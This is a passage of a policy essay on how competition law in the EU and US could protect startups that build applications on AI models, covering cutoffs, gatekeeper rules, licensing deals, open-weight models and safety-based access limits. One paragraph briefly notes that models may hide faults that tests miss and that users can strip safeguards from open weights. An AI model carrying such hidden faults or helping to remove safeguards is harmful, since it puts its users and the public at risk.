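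A much narrower rule could require providers to give customers several months' notice before cutting them off, except in an emergency. Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice. The rule would give most firms time to switch suppliers and put little burden on providers, though it would not save a firm that has no other supplier.

### What Europe already requires

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) looks well suited to the problem because it forbids the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to favour their own services in various ways. But the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists 23 regulated services, and none is an AI model. The seven gatekeepers it lists include Google's parent Alphabet but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

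The think tank ICLE points out that a company offering only AI cannot become a gatekeeper unless its product fits an existing category, such as search engines or virtual assistants. In its April 2026 review, the Commission decided not to amend the law for now, but promised to assess further whether some AI services are virtual assistants. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, wants the Commission to designate the dominant assistants immediately and to investigate whether AI models need their own category.

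That second demand matters more to application firms. If the Commission classed ChatGPT as a virtual assistant, it could regulate how OpenAI treats other companies' services in the chatbot, but perhaps not the terms on which OpenAI sells its models to a legal startup.

ChatGPT came under stricter European rules on 31 August 2026 through a different law, the Digital Services Act. According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), its search function is now subject to duties such as risk assessments and independent audits. These duties don't entitle application firms to equal terms.

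The European Commission has done more to help AI companies reach users. In July 2026 it ordered Google to give rival assistants access to Android features that Gemini uses, and users are due to benefit from July 2027. Google must also share search data with rival search engines, including chatbots that search, from January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

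In June 2026, the European Commission used ordinary antitrust law against Meta, which had banned rival AI assistants from WhatsApp in October 2025 and later let them back for a fee. According to *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the fee had much the same effect as the ban. The Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days and maintain it until the investigation ends.

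Both orders help anyone who wants to launch an assistant, including a new firm, but they do not help a firm whose product runs on Gemini and competes with one of Google's own applications.

The WhatsApp order came almost eight months after the original ban. That is faster than the five to ten years Besanson expects of antitrust cases, but a small company could run out of money in the meantime. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues for preventing market power in AI services before it forms, because European and American authorities spent more than a decade trying to discipline Google in search, largely without success. But regulators who act early risk locking in rules for a market whose leader may be different next year.

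### Customers' data

Ramzanali and Rajan's draft would bar a provider from using "nonpublic business information derived from a third-party app" to compete with that app. This would make copying less likely, and it may also make customers more willing to send a provider their documents. The DMA already puts a similar duty on gatekeepers for their regulated services.

Such a rule is hard to enforce because a provider can tell from its invoices which application firms are growing. To comply, the provider would have to keep this information from the people who choose new products, and outsiders would struggle to check whether it had. The ban would also achieve less as AI makes copying cheaper.

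### Deals that resemble purchases

Merger control can stop a provider from buying a promising rival, but the provider may get most of what it wants by licensing the rival's technology and hiring its staff. In December 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to pay $17bn to license technology from the chip startup Groq, and hired several Groq executives, including the founder. The licence was non-exclusive, so Groq could in principle sell the technology to others.

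The US Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its licensing deal with the AI startup Groq to avoid antitrust scrutiny, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). Nvidia says the deal shows the American system rewarding entrepreneurs. Google's $2.4bn deal for Windsurf's leaders and technology had a similar form, and Ramzanali and Rajan say such deals are designed to evade review.

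Regulators could treat a deal as a merger whenever the buyer gets a startup's key people and the right to use its main technology. This would close a gap in merger rules and protect the remaining staff and shareholders, who can otherwise end up with a company that has lost its leaders.

Nvidia still has a point about rewards. Suppose a founder can spend $4m on a startup with a 5% chance of success and, if it succeeds, sell it to a dominant provider for $100m or to another buyer for $60m. If regulators block the sale to the provider, the expected payoff falls from $5m to $3m, and the startup is no longer worth founding. But the same decision may help a competing founder, because the provider does not get the technology. If that founder also has to spend $4m for a chance at $100m, raising the chance of success from 4% to 5% makes a venture that would only have broken even worth starting.

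Stricter control therefore helps founders who want to compete with a provider and hurts those who want to sell to one. A general ban would probably do more harm than good, since it would cut entry into business software by an estimated 8% to 20%. Reviewing purchases by the few leading providers is easier to justify, particularly when there is another bidder. The DMA requires gatekeepers to disclose planned acquisitions, but this duty does not apply to OpenAI, Anthropic or Nvidia.

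### Separating models from applications

A government could bar companies that sell models from also selling applications. Model providers would then have no motive to treat application firms badly, and those firms would not face a rival product from their own provider. For founders, this would be the strongest protection against a provider's market power.

A ban would also deprive customers of products they like. Brookings says a ban "makes no sense", especially in coding, where providers bring skills that others lack. Besanson would use separation only as a last resort because it eliminates the savings from making a model and an application together.

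The boundary would also be hard to draw. ChatGPT is an application, so a strict rule would force OpenAI to sell its best-known product. A looser rule that allowed a general chatbot but banned one built for legal work would achieve little once the general chatbot could draft a good contract.

### Open-weight models and their risks

Open-weight models make it easier to leave a provider, without needing a regulator to inspect anyone's service. Governments could support them by paying for computing power, funding their development or buying products that use them. But a developer that releases its weights can still set terms on their use through a licence. Ramzanali and Rajan note that Meta required some large users of its Llama models to sign agreements, which it could in theory have used to discriminate.

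For many startups, the alternative to an American provider is currently a Chinese one. Investor Martin Casado, quoted by Brookings, estimates an "80% chance" that a startup seeking funding from his firm uses a Chinese open-source model. Brookings argues that such models would let application firms get around an American blockade.

The Republican chairs of two US House committees see this dependence as a security risk. Their report of 20 November 2026 names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor among the companies using Chinese models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

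These recommendations are not law. If Congress adopted only the restrictions, a startup selling to a government agency would have to go back to the providers it hoped to avoid. Founders would therefore lose least if good American open models came before the restrictions.

The chairs' concern deserves to be taken seriously because a model can contain hidden faults that ordinary tests miss, even if a firm runs a Chinese model on its own computers and sends no data to China. Whatever country a model comes from, nobody can recall its weights once they are published or stop users from removing its safeguards. If an open model were good enough to replace the best closed ones in cybersecurity, criminals could use it too.

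### Is a restriction about safety or competition?

Anthropic had a plausible safety reason for giving its cybersecurity model Claude Mythos Preview to only a few partners. But Anthropic and OpenAI also expect to sell protection against the attacks that such models make easier. Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) write in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* that cyber-defence is about to become a major line of business for both companies. A security startup without the restricted model might then have to compete against a supplier that has it.

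A neutrality rule that gave every customer the strongest model would be reckless. Erik Bernhardsson, a co-founder of the AI infrastructure company Modal, told Dotan and colleagues that a vulnerable system can now be hacked in a few hours. But the rule would be useless if it exempted everything a provider called a safety measure.

Ramzanali and Rajan want exceptions for fraud and security risks, but their draft does not quite create them. It says that the law doesn't require a provider to protect against malicious activity. Presumably they meant that the law doesn't prevent a provider from doing so.

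Besanson's proposal is more developed. A restriction would attract scrutiny when the gap between the restricted and ordinary models, multiplied by the share of customers excluded, exceeded 0.2. With Besanson's figures for Mythos Preview, a gap of 25% to 40% and an exclusion of 95%, the result is between 0.24 and 0.38. The provider would then have to:

- publish its reasons before it enforces the restriction;
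- admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need, including competitors;
- state the technical conditions for a wider release and review them regularly.

The first condition would have ruled out the hidden safeguards that Anthropic planned for Claude Fable 5. Besanson judged in April 2026 that the Mythos restriction met all three conditions. That judgment seems generous, since about 12 partners could hardly include every company with a legitimate need to find flaws in its software.

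A regulator could check the second condition by comparing which applicants get access. For example, 100 security firms might pass the same independent inspection and then apply to use a restricted model.

| Applicants that passed the inspection | Applied | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Compete with the provider's security product | 50 | 10 |
| Do not compete with it | 50 | 40 |

Safety probably doesn't explain this difference, because both groups met the same standard. If the provider had admitted ten from each group, it would have passed the test but still had an advantage over the 40 competitors it turned away, because it can always use its own model. The regulator should therefore also check whether the provider sells a product based on the restricted model. It could forbid such sales until equally secure outsiders can use the model too, but hospitals and power companies would then have to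 wait for protection they may need urgently.

The EU's Digital Markets Act lets a gatekeeper limit access to its operating system only by "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures that protect the system's integrity. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, explains that in an earlier decision on Apple, the European Commission rejected distrust of outsiders as a reason for limiting access, because nobody but the gatekeeper can verify it.

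Its July 2026 decision on Google is more lenient. Of the 12 Android features that Google must open to rival assistants, five are restricted, including the ability to control other apps. Google may require a rival to first get a certificate from Google or from an authority that Google approves. Google also chooses the body that hears appeals. One possible condition is that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and no simple test can determine whether an assistant meets it.

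An assistant that controls a person's phone can do much more damage than a pair of headphones, so some inspection is reasonable, but a competitor should not run it. An independent body could apply published tests to every applicant and to the provider's own product. It would need to decide only whether a less restrictive measure would be as safe, without working out the provider's motives, which are probably mixed.

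Regulators can also reject a weak excuse when they see the evidence. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that Meta argued technical pressures justified keeping rival assistants off WhatsApp, and that the European Commission disagreed. Safety claims about a new model will usually be harder to judge, because the provider knows far more about the model than anyone else.

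### When the competitor is AI itself

None of these rules addresses the possibility that AI will replace founders even in a fully competitive market. Once models could invent products and run companies, investors would have little reason to pay a human founder, even if every AI provider obeyed the rules. Support for open-weight models could hasten this by making capable AI cheaper.

Proposals for broad ownership of AI address the consequences of AI dominance. One is the public AI fund that would draw on royalties and shareholdings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2021), proposed another in *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, large companies would give a national fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of the value of their land. The fund would make payments to every American adult, which Altman estimated would reach about $13,500 a year after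 a decade. Altman has also suggested giving everyone a share of computing power.

Payments like these make failure less frightening, especially for people with low wages and no savings. They do not raise the value of success, because a founder would still face AI-run rivals. They also leave a large gap in resources. If one attempt at a company costs $200,000, a person would have to save every payment for almost 15 years to make one, while a large investment fund could pay for hundreds at once. Fifteen people who pooled their payments could make one attempt a year.
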